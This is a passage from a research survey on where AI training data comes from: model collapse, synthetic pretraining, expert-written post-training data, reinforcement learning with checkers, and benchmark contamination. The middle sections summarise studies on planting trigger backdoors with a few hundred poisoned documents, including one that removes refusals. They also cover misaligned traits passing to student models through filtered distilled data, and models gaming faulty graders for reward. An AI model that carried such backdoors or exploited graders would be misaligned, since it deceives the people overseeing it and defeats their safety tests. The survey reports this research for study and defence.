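Suppose one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions a rare bird. A perfect model of that collection would mention the bird in one of every 1,000 sentences on average. If it writes 1,000 sentences for the next model to train on, the chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one will mention it. If two of the sentences mention the bird, its share doubles, but the share keeps changing at random with each generation until it reaches zero or 100%. The chance that it eventually reaches 100% equals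 the bird's original share, 0.1%, so the bird has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

Real models add two more kinds of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and training may not find the best version of the model. As a result, later generations of models also produce text that the original model would never have produced.

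The experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Successors trained only on the previous model's output did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first successor wrote of a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The decline was minor when every generation also received a random tenth of the original text.

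The test may slightly exaggerate the loss, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids unusual wording. The larger objection is that developers keep their real data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two approaches, replacing the old data and adding to it, using sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error with each generation, while keeping the original stories and all the synthetic ones held it level or lowered it. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because replacing the data with an equally large, fully synthetic set still made the models worse, though more slowly.

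They also proved a version of the result for linear regression. Let E be the test error of the first model. After n generations, the error is roughly:

- E · n, if each new dataset replaces the last
- E · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), if it replaces the last but keeps growing
- at most E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulate

After 100 generations these come to 100, about 5.2 and at most about 1.6 times the original error. The last sum stays below 1.65 however long the process runs. But in the experiments on images, the error of a face generator still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared from its pictures.

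*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) summarises a harsher theoretical result, strong model collapse, in which even a small proportion of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that the error stays bounded, not that it keeps falling. A developer could therefore keep the error bounded and still find that more data of the same mixture no longer helps.

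Neither result is a strong objection to distillation as practised by followers, who usually distil only once, from a teacher into a student that has already trained on a great deal of human text. But the first step of the bird argument still applies, because a student can't learn from its teacher's answers what almost never appears in them.

### One round of synthetic pretraining

Evidence on a single round of synthetic pretraining is mostly encouraging when the synthetic text stays close to a real source. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. The synthetic text came from a 7-billion-parameter model, which rewrote web pages and, separately, wrote textbook chapters from a few keywords.

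With large training sets, a mixture of one third rewritten web pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on web text, and training only on generated textbooks was clearly worse. The web text was an unfiltered crawl, so a good filter might have provided part of the speed-up. The researchers call their evidence on model collapse mixed, because rewriting caused no visible decline but mixtures with textbooks showed patterns that the theory predicts. This makes sense if a rewritten page keeps the rare facts of the original, while a generated textbook chapter contains only what the model happens to produce about a topic.

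Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a harder baseline, DCLM's filtered web text. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on that text averaged 13.8 over 12 benchmarks. One trained on half filtered web text and half web pages rewritten as maths problems averaged 15.3. A model with only 1 billion parameters did the rewriting. Using a 27-billion-parameter model instead gave a slightly lower average (14.8), so a follower doesn't need access to a frontier model for this kind of work.

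Rewriting can also help when good text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that faithfully rewriting a limited collection was worth up to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating it, with no sign of collapse.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias, describes SYNTH, a training dataset that contains no web pages. It consists of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Those two had also been briefly fine-tuned to teach them the answer format.

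But when Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on SYNTH, it averaged 10.0, well below the 13.8 for DCLM. The question-and-answer habits a model learns from SYNTH did not help on their tests, and DCLM was a stronger rival than either dataset in Pleias's own comparisons. A clean dataset can also cover too little. The Pleias models lagged on benchmarks that need broad web knowledge, and their developers attribute this to the limited set of sources.

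### Poison that does not dilute

Some flaws are deliberate. An attacker can plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, which implied that bigger datasets were safer.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested whether poisoned documents could plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text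 as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The voting analogy suggests why the clean text did so little. A true sentence about Paris competes with a false one because both answer the same question, but no clean document contains the trigger, so none of them provides evidence about what should follow it. This also explains how a model can tolerate vast amounts of junk and still learn from a few hundred documents.

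It is less clear how long the damage lasts. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened as they continued pretraining on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Fine-tuning data was also vulnerable. When they taught a model to drop its refusals after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. It is still unknown whether more complicated behaviours would require more poisoned documents.

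A developer who stops filtering web data risks poisoning that average loss can't measure. A poisoned model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger, so ordinary benchmarks won't reveal it either.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can also pass on a flaw that nobody planted in the text and no reader could find there. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

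In a more worrying version, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that fine-tuning on insecure code had made broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or hostile answers. It wrote reasoning traces for grade-school maths problems, and the researchers removed every trace that had a wrong answer or looked suspicious, 56% of the total. Students trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Some of those answers recommended murder. Developers usually clean distilled reasoning data by checking that each trace ends in the right answer, but that check did not protect these students.

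The effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model, or from models that behave almost identically. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably influence other models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which influenced each other and reportedly share a starting point.

Cloud and colleagues prove that something like this must happen when the changes are small. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher's parameters have moved a small distance Δ from the shared starting point, and let J describe how the outputs for some input change as the parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step to reduce that difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this and the teacher's own move is

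Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. This is not guaranteed if the student starts from a different point than the teacher.

This condition protects many followers. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students, for instance, did not start from the same model as R1. The protection may be incomplete, since experiments with small image classifiers suggest that a student can become vulnerable if it first learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour closely. Companies that distil their own models are more exposed, because their teachers and students often share a starting point.

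### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can cause a student model to pick up a hidden trait, although earlier work found that it nearly eliminated ordinary subliminal learning. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular name. A student trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote without the instruction, for prompts without the name, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for equally long on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

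The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone tends to tie the German habit to the task, which is more prominent. The habit then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve the task. In the clean lists, the task appears without the name or German, so training ties the habit to the name instead. General instruction data, which offers no such contrast, did not create the German backdoor.

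The effect can occur without a teacher model. In one experiment, a model was trained only on answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, each paired with an instruction to exploit them. It gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the rate under that instruction was 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture stayed near the untrained model's rate under a normal instruction.

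These were small open-weight models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers constructed the poisoned data themselves, so nobody knows how often the effect arises by accident. They suggest it could happen when a developer distils several specialists into one student, as DeepSeek did for V4. A specialist with an unwanted trait would supply the poisoned data, and the others would supply clean data for contrast. The student might then show the trait only in that specialist's field, and a safety test that didn't cover that field would miss it.

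## Does the last stretch to the frontier need curated or proprietary data?

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but each piece costs far more. Downloading a web page costs almost nothing, while a lawyer or programmer may spend hours on a single post-training example. If a shortage of good data holds followers back, it most likely does so in post-training. Yet some researchers have trained strong reasoning models on about a thousand examples, and at least two developers have trained such models without deliberately copying another model's reasoning.

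### What the leading companies buy

ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, Katya, who lost her work to AI and then took a job training it. The job came from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people on the project made up requests that a chatbot's users might send, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

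The ideal answers can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the lists as rubrics for reinforcement learning. ifeng reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write such standards, because no program can test a financial analysis or an advertisement.

Developers also buy practice environments. Each combines a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of some office software, with a task and a way to check whether the model completed it. Demand has moved from labels to tasks, environments and checkers, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). In July 2026, Mercor bought a startup that designs environments, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

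Nobody publishes the total that developers spend on all this, but the suppliers' revenue gives some idea. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. The Information found those figures in a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relayed them. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or some $400 million in six months. Its rival Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report that Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) cites.

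Followers can buy data from the same suppliers as the frontier laboratories. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says that developers of open models now use the services Mercor built for frontier laboratories. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms.

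Other estimates are much lower. Huxiu puts China's total core budget for high-end data at between one and two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) says that one American supplier with Chinese customers got only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from China, though a Chinese state outlet has a reason to prefer a small number. The estimates cover different categories of data and may all be rough, but even the lowest implies that Chinese developers have access to the market.

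### What a thousand examples can do

The case for small datasets goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts and answers. The researchers picked 750 of these from online forums and guides and wrote the other 250 themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what kind of answer to give. Gudibande and colleagues reached much the same view that year.

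Two experiments in early 2025 extended the idea to long reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 problems and kept 1,000 that were clean, hard and varied. A Gemini model wrote the reasoning trace for each. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%.

Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on a 30-problem exam, one more problem solved than with the selected 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, four fewer problems than with the selected 1,000. Careful selection saved a great deal of compute here but did not produce a better model than using all the examples.

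*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on the same exam after fine-tuning the same starting model on 817 examples. The example solutions came partly from DeepSeek's R1. When the researchers fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on those examples, it scored only about 10%. The newer model's pretraining had included far more mathematics, and fine-tuning trained it to apply that mathematics, though leaked test questions may also have raised its score.

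Both datasets are therefore curated and distilled. Researchers chose the problems, and a stronger model supplied most or all of the reasoning. A university group can assemble such a dataset in weeks if it has access to such a model and someone else has already released a strong pretrained model.

### Why larger recipes still win

A thousand examples are enough to bring out a strong 32-billion-parameter model's ability in competition mathematics. Smaller student models, and models that also have to write code and follow awkward instructions, seem to need many more. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to design a dataset of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on them scored 53% on AIME 2025.

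Several of the project's findings contradict common ideas about data quality. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of many. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on benchmarks. Discarding answers that failed a check made little difference, presumably because a trace with a wrong final answer still shows how to set up a problem and test a step. The researchers collected 16 answers to each question, an easy way to enlarge the dataset.

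Ettinger and colleagues went further for Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set holds about 20 billion tokens. To choose sources, they started with 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, added up to 100,000 from one candidate source at a time, and retrained a small model each time to see which test scores improved. Every source improved at least one score. They also removed traces that were unfinished, repetitive or mentioned other developers' models.

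For the preference stage, the Olmo team paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one and trained Olmo to prefer the larger model's answers. Training directly on those better answers made Olmo worse, because it had already learned about as much as it could from imitating such text, but learning from the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it. A weak model's poor answers were therefore useful training data when they were labelled as answers to avoid.

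This required a lot of compute but very little work from hired experts. Interconnects says that the Olmo team used millions of GPU hours, from an American government supercomputer and donated cloud credits, to generate synthetic data, and that a fine-tuning set ten times as large would be very reasonable. A follower without such grants can instead pay by the token to use another company's API, which Interconnects describes as a shortcut to more compute.

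### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need worked solutions, because the model writes its own. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its first in-house reasoning model, describes the procedure in detail.

The model first makes a group of attempts at one problem, up to 128 in Microsoft's case. A checker then gives each attempt a reward, R. Each attempt i next receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

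Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. A cap on the size of each change keeps one unusual batch from badly damaging the model. The improved model then attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats for thousands of steps.

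When all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Microsoft therefore samples 16 attempts first and continues to the full 128 only if between 1 and 12 of them succeed. It trains on the problem only if the model solves it in 10% to 80% of the 128 attempts. A problem that is too hard now may fall into that range after a few hundred more training steps, so the training problems get harder as the model improves.

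### R1-Zero and the cold start

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that RLVR can produce long reasoning in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on examples of it. The company trained R1-Zero from its pretrained model V3-Base by rewarding correct answers and a simple format. During training, the model's traces grew much longer and it began to recheck its own work. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting, and it scored 95.9% on a 500-problem version of MATH.

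DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. But public text in 2024 contained few long reasoning traces, so R1-Zero can't have copied much of its method from them.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a cold start, fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand readable traces before any reinforcement learning. To make the traces, DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve problems, kept the clear and correct solutions, and had people and another DeepSeek model tidy the wording.

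Fine-tuning on those traces alone raised the model's AIME score to 59.0%, achieving most of the gain that R1-Zero had made through reinforcement learning. The model also met the requirements on 72% of prompts in one instruction-following test, compared with 47% for R1-Zero. After further rounds of training, the finished R1 scored only about two points above R1-Zero on AIME. The cold start made the model's output easier to read and gave it a much better starting point, but had little effect on its final mathematics score.

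This suggests that a competitor's reasoning traces can replace the early, clumsy part of a follower's search. A developer that can't get them may have to use more compute at the start, or generate its own traces as DeepSeek did.

### A large model without a teacher

*Microsoft strikes out on its own* notes that Microsoft distilled OpenAI's models to make its Phi series and fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to make another model. For MAI-Thinking-1, the company set out to avoid learning from other companies' models. It pretrained a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token, on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing. It used no synthetic text at that stage and tried to remove AI-written pages from what it collected. Reinforcement learning then began from a model that, according to Microsoft AI, had not previously been exposed to reasoning traces.

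MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* compares this with 95.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison leaves out newer models, and the test can't distinguish well between these models because they all score above 90%. In a blind comparison of answers, people preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet, but by so little that *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* (Bouchard, 2026) calls it basically a tie.

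Microsoft says it avoided distilling other companies' models, but it did fine-tune on traces from its own. When small numerical errors caused some early reinforcement learning runs to collapse, the team gathered about a million successful traces from the run so far, fine-tuned a fresh mid-trained model on them and continued from there. Microsoft also trained separate specialists for science, for agents, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them by fine-tuning one model on their traces.

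No filter removes every AI-written page from 30 trillion tokens, and public reasoning traces have become common since R1. DeepSeek's cold start shows that a few thousand traces can have a large effect when a model trains on them directly. The same traces would probably matter much less scattered through a huge crawl, but an outsider can't rule out that they helped.

Microsoft didn't use a teacher model's solutions, but it still curated its data, putting the effort that other developers put into collecting solutions into collecting questions. Its science training drew on more than five million problems with checkable answers, including about 550,000 especially hard ones. The problems came from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and commercial suppliers. Microsoft used language models to find the questions, match them with answers that were sometimes printed in another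 chapter, and rewrite multiple-choice questions so that the model being trained couldn't score by guessing. Bouchard argues that Microsoft also put a lot of science and code into mid-training to make up for the missing teacher traces.

### What RLVR still needs

The starting model has to succeed sometimes. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, it has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in Microsoft's first 16 attempts, and the problem will almost never pass the later 10% threshold. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models failed. Because of the threshold, good pretraining, or a cold start, also determines which problems the model can begin to learn from.

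Checkers have to be right. A model that finds a way to pass a faulty test gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training reinforces the trick. If a test rejects correct work, training steers the model away from a good approach. Huxiu reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate across the whole set is probably lower, but these faults remained even after people had reviewed the set by hand.

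Microsoft looked for faulty answers in its own problems by checking where its strongest solver's answers rarely matched the textbook's. A judge model then compared the two answers, unlabeled and in random order. Microsoft dropped the problem if the judge chose the solver's answer and kept it as a hard problem if the judge chose the textbook's. The method takes few resources, but it will discard some correct answers when the solver and the judge make the same mistake.

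Compute is harder to cut. As Interconnects points out, generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the attempts can't come from another company's model. Microsoft allowed up to 128,000 tokens per attempt late in training, so 128 attempts at one very hard problem could use about 16 million tokens. The team began with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it in stages, which greatly reduced the compute used while the model was still weak.

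The model must also practice the kinds of tasks it will have to do. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on programming tasks built from real code repositories, with a sandbox where it could run commands, but according to Bouchard it never trained in the kind of terminal environment that Terminal-Bench uses. GPT-5.4 scored about twice as high on that test. Some practice does carry over to other tasks. Microsoft found that training on science problems improved its model's work as a software agent, although training on agent tasks neither helped nor hurt its science scores.

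### Environments as the new proprietary data

If practice decides what a model can do, the best environments could give their owner the kind of lead that exclusive text was once expected to give. Environments also don't leak the way text does, because a customer who queries a model sees its answers but not the tasks it practised on or the programs that graded it. According to Huxiu, some buyers in China have paid for exclusive rights to data, which they would have little reason to do if rivals could easily get the same data elsewhere.

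But the materials for many environments are public. Microsoft made its programming environments from code repositories and its science problems partly from textbooks, and others can do the same if they have the engineers. Commercial suppliers also want as many customers as they can get. EconoTimes reports that American firms have sold some environments to Chinese laboratories. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office to win clients there, including Chinese model developers.

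A follower that collects a leader's successful work on agent tasks gets some of the benefit of training environments it has never seen. In Lu's experiment, a fresh copy of a model needed only a small fraction of the steps to match a version that had been through reinforcement learning. The follower won't get the full benefit, since long tasks are the hardest to distil and commercial models usually hide their reasoning. Exclusive environments probably give their owner a temporary lead, and the owner has to keep making new ones to maintain it.

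### Work that no program can check

The case for proprietary data is strongest for work that can't be checked automatically. A model can practise algebra with a program that checks its answers, but a person has to judge whether a legal memo would satisfy a demanding client. Records of real work are valuable here because they show what people asked for, what they rejected and how they fixed a plan that went wrong, and little of this is on the public web.

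Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Interconnects, uses this to explain which Chinese laboratories Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent companies. Laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance or Xiaomi can draw on data from their parent company's products, so they need a competitor's outputs less. This explanation fits, but it rests on only three accusations, and Anthropic may not have caught the others.

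Developers are willing to pay for such records. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has been looking to buy code, chat logs, emails and recorded meetings from startups that have closed or been sold, for up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Huxiu, a single record of a user's steps through a task can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan in China, and a record of a complete piece of work about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. The founder of one profitable app recalled asking a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend urged the founder to sell the app's data instead. If training on a stronger model's outputs supplied everything DeepSeek needed, the company would have little reason to pay for such data.

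China's supply of expert data work is growing fast, though its quality is uneven. Interconnected found no full-fledged data industry there in mid-2026, and one lab's researchers said local suppliers had wasted their time. By September, Alibaba and ByteDance were running platforms that paid teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

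Huxiu describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the workers at the end earned 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Suppliers also delivered batches in which the first 5% was careful work and the rest was padding. Buyers have started to train one model with a supplier's data and one without it, and to blacklist the supplier if the data makes no difference. A high price for expert data is therefore weak evidence that it improves models, and the comparisons that would show whether it does are mostly private.

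## How do contamination and benchmark gaming inflate scores?

Outsiders mostly have to rely on published benchmark scores to judge how close a follower is to the frontier, but a score can rise without the model becoming more capable. The model may have trained on the test questions, word for word or reworded, through web text or a teacher model's outputs. Developers can also train for a test's format, or try many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

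### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model can solve a share a of a test's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share m of them. Its score is then

m + (1 − m) · a = a + m · (1 − a)

A model that would score 60% on a test without contamination scores 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the questions. If the best models are gaining 2 points a month on that test, the extra 8 points make a trailing model look four months closer to them than it is.

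The same leak adds only 2 points to a model that can solve 90% of the questions, because it has fewer wrong answers to replace. Leaks therefore tend to narrow gaps measured in points. If a leader's true ability is 80%, a follower's is 60% and both have memorised a fifth of the test, they score 84% and 68%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. But the gap in months can stay the same. If all the leader's earlier models had the same leak, its measured progress also slows, from 2 points a month to 1.6, so the follower is ten months behind with or without the leak. Leaks distort estimates of the lag in months mainly when one side has memorised more of the test than the other.

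The formula assumes the memorised questions are a random sample. If they are mostly easy ones that the model would have solved anyway, the leak inflates the score less.

### A fresh copy of an old test

The simplest way to measure contamination is to write a new version of the test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They named the set GSM1k and kept it private.

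The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. When the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 of the new ones. So if a model did clearly worse on the new set, harder problems were probably not the reason.

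The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models dropped little or not at all. The models that dropped most also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions, as one would expect if they had trained on them, although the correlation was only moderate. Even models with inflated scores could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but solved more than half of them.

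The leading companies' models may also have seen GSM8K but no longer needed to remember it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation over cleaner data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The formula above also supports this explanation, since a leak adds almost nothing to a score when true ability is near 100%. GSM1k is therefore weak evidence of how much of a harder test those companies' models had memorised.

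### The same question in other words

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching the training data for long stretches of text from the test. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily a reworded question can get past such a filter. For example, a filter that looks for runs of ten words finds no match between a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" and a version in which they "produce 16 eggs each day", with the rest of the problem reworded in the same way.

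Researchers reworded whole tests and trained small models on them. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, about the level of GPT-4. A coding model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. These gains show a worst case, since the Llama model trained on every reworded MMLU question 16 times, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

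In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental contamination in Olmo 3. They searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining text for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked, with easier problems more likely to have one. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed this. Outsiders could find the error only because the Allen Institute publishes its data, so it is no reason to think that Olmo 3 is worse than other models.

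They then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write reasoning traces for reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Fine-tuning the smaller Olmo 3 model on these traces raised its accuracy from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half it had never seen. The model had evidently learned how to solve this kind of puzzle, not just particular answers. Its score on another set of detective stories stayed at about 28%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the new skill was narrow. But 28% is close to the score from guessing on that test, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

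The result was different for the Python exercises, where training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points and the score on HumanEval, a separate test, by almost 12. This looks more like learning from practice than cheating. The score is a roughly accurate guide for someone who wants a model to write short Python functions, but it is misleading as a measure of general reasoning.

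In a final experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with reworded MuSR questions, a proportion they considered realistic. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without the duplicates. About 6 of Olmo's 11 points came from the clean copy getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The proportion also may not be realistic for MuSR, because the researchers took it from MBPP, which consists of basic Python exercises of a kind common on the web. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

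### Contamination through a teacher

A developer that distils a stronger model can pick up test questions even if its web text is clean. The most likely source is the prompts, because popular collections of maths problems often closely resemble the tests. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test questions in MathInstruct, a collection used for fine-tuning, compared with only 79 in MATH's own training set. When a prompt contains a test question, the stronger model supplies a worked solution, and the usual check on the final answer helps ensure that the solution is right.

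A teacher model can also generate training questions that closely match a benchmark's. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming tasks and answers generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the test. One of them asks for the sum of all the numbers from 1 to n, which any programming course might set as an exercise, so the match does not prove that OpenAI's model had memorised HumanEval. Either way, training a student model on these problems can raise its HumanEval score.

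It is harder to show that a teacher can pass on memorised answers through text about something else. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA, then distilled them into students using unrelated medical exam questions. One student was a two-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. It scored 73.9% on GPQA, compared with 25.8%, about the rate for guessing, when trained without a contaminated teacher. OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, scored 77.3%.

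Followers rarely face the conditions behind that alarming result, because the students learned from the teacher's scores for each answer, which a customer of a commercial API does not get. The effect was also much weaker in a more modern student, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 39.4% when its teacher scored 100%. *Training on the Test Model*, a 2024 paper on models that rank search results, found that contaminated teachers could improve their students' benchmark results, but those students also had access to the teachers' internal scores.

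Two of the same researchers later tested students that saw only text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA and had them answer 3,000 general questions. Four students trained on those answers improved on GPQA by an average of 4.8 points, about a seventh of the teachers' gain. Students trained only on lists of numbers written by the teachers improved by 3.2 points. As a control, the researchers trained the smallest student on text from a teacher that had never seen GPQA. The general answers then gave no improvement, but the lists of numbers still raised its score by 2 points, so most of the numbers' effect on that student did not come from the leak.

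These effects are small. The version of GPQA they used has only 198 questions, so the smallest student's 5-point gain is about ten more correct answers. All the students started near 25%, the score expected from guessing, and most of the results come from a single training run.

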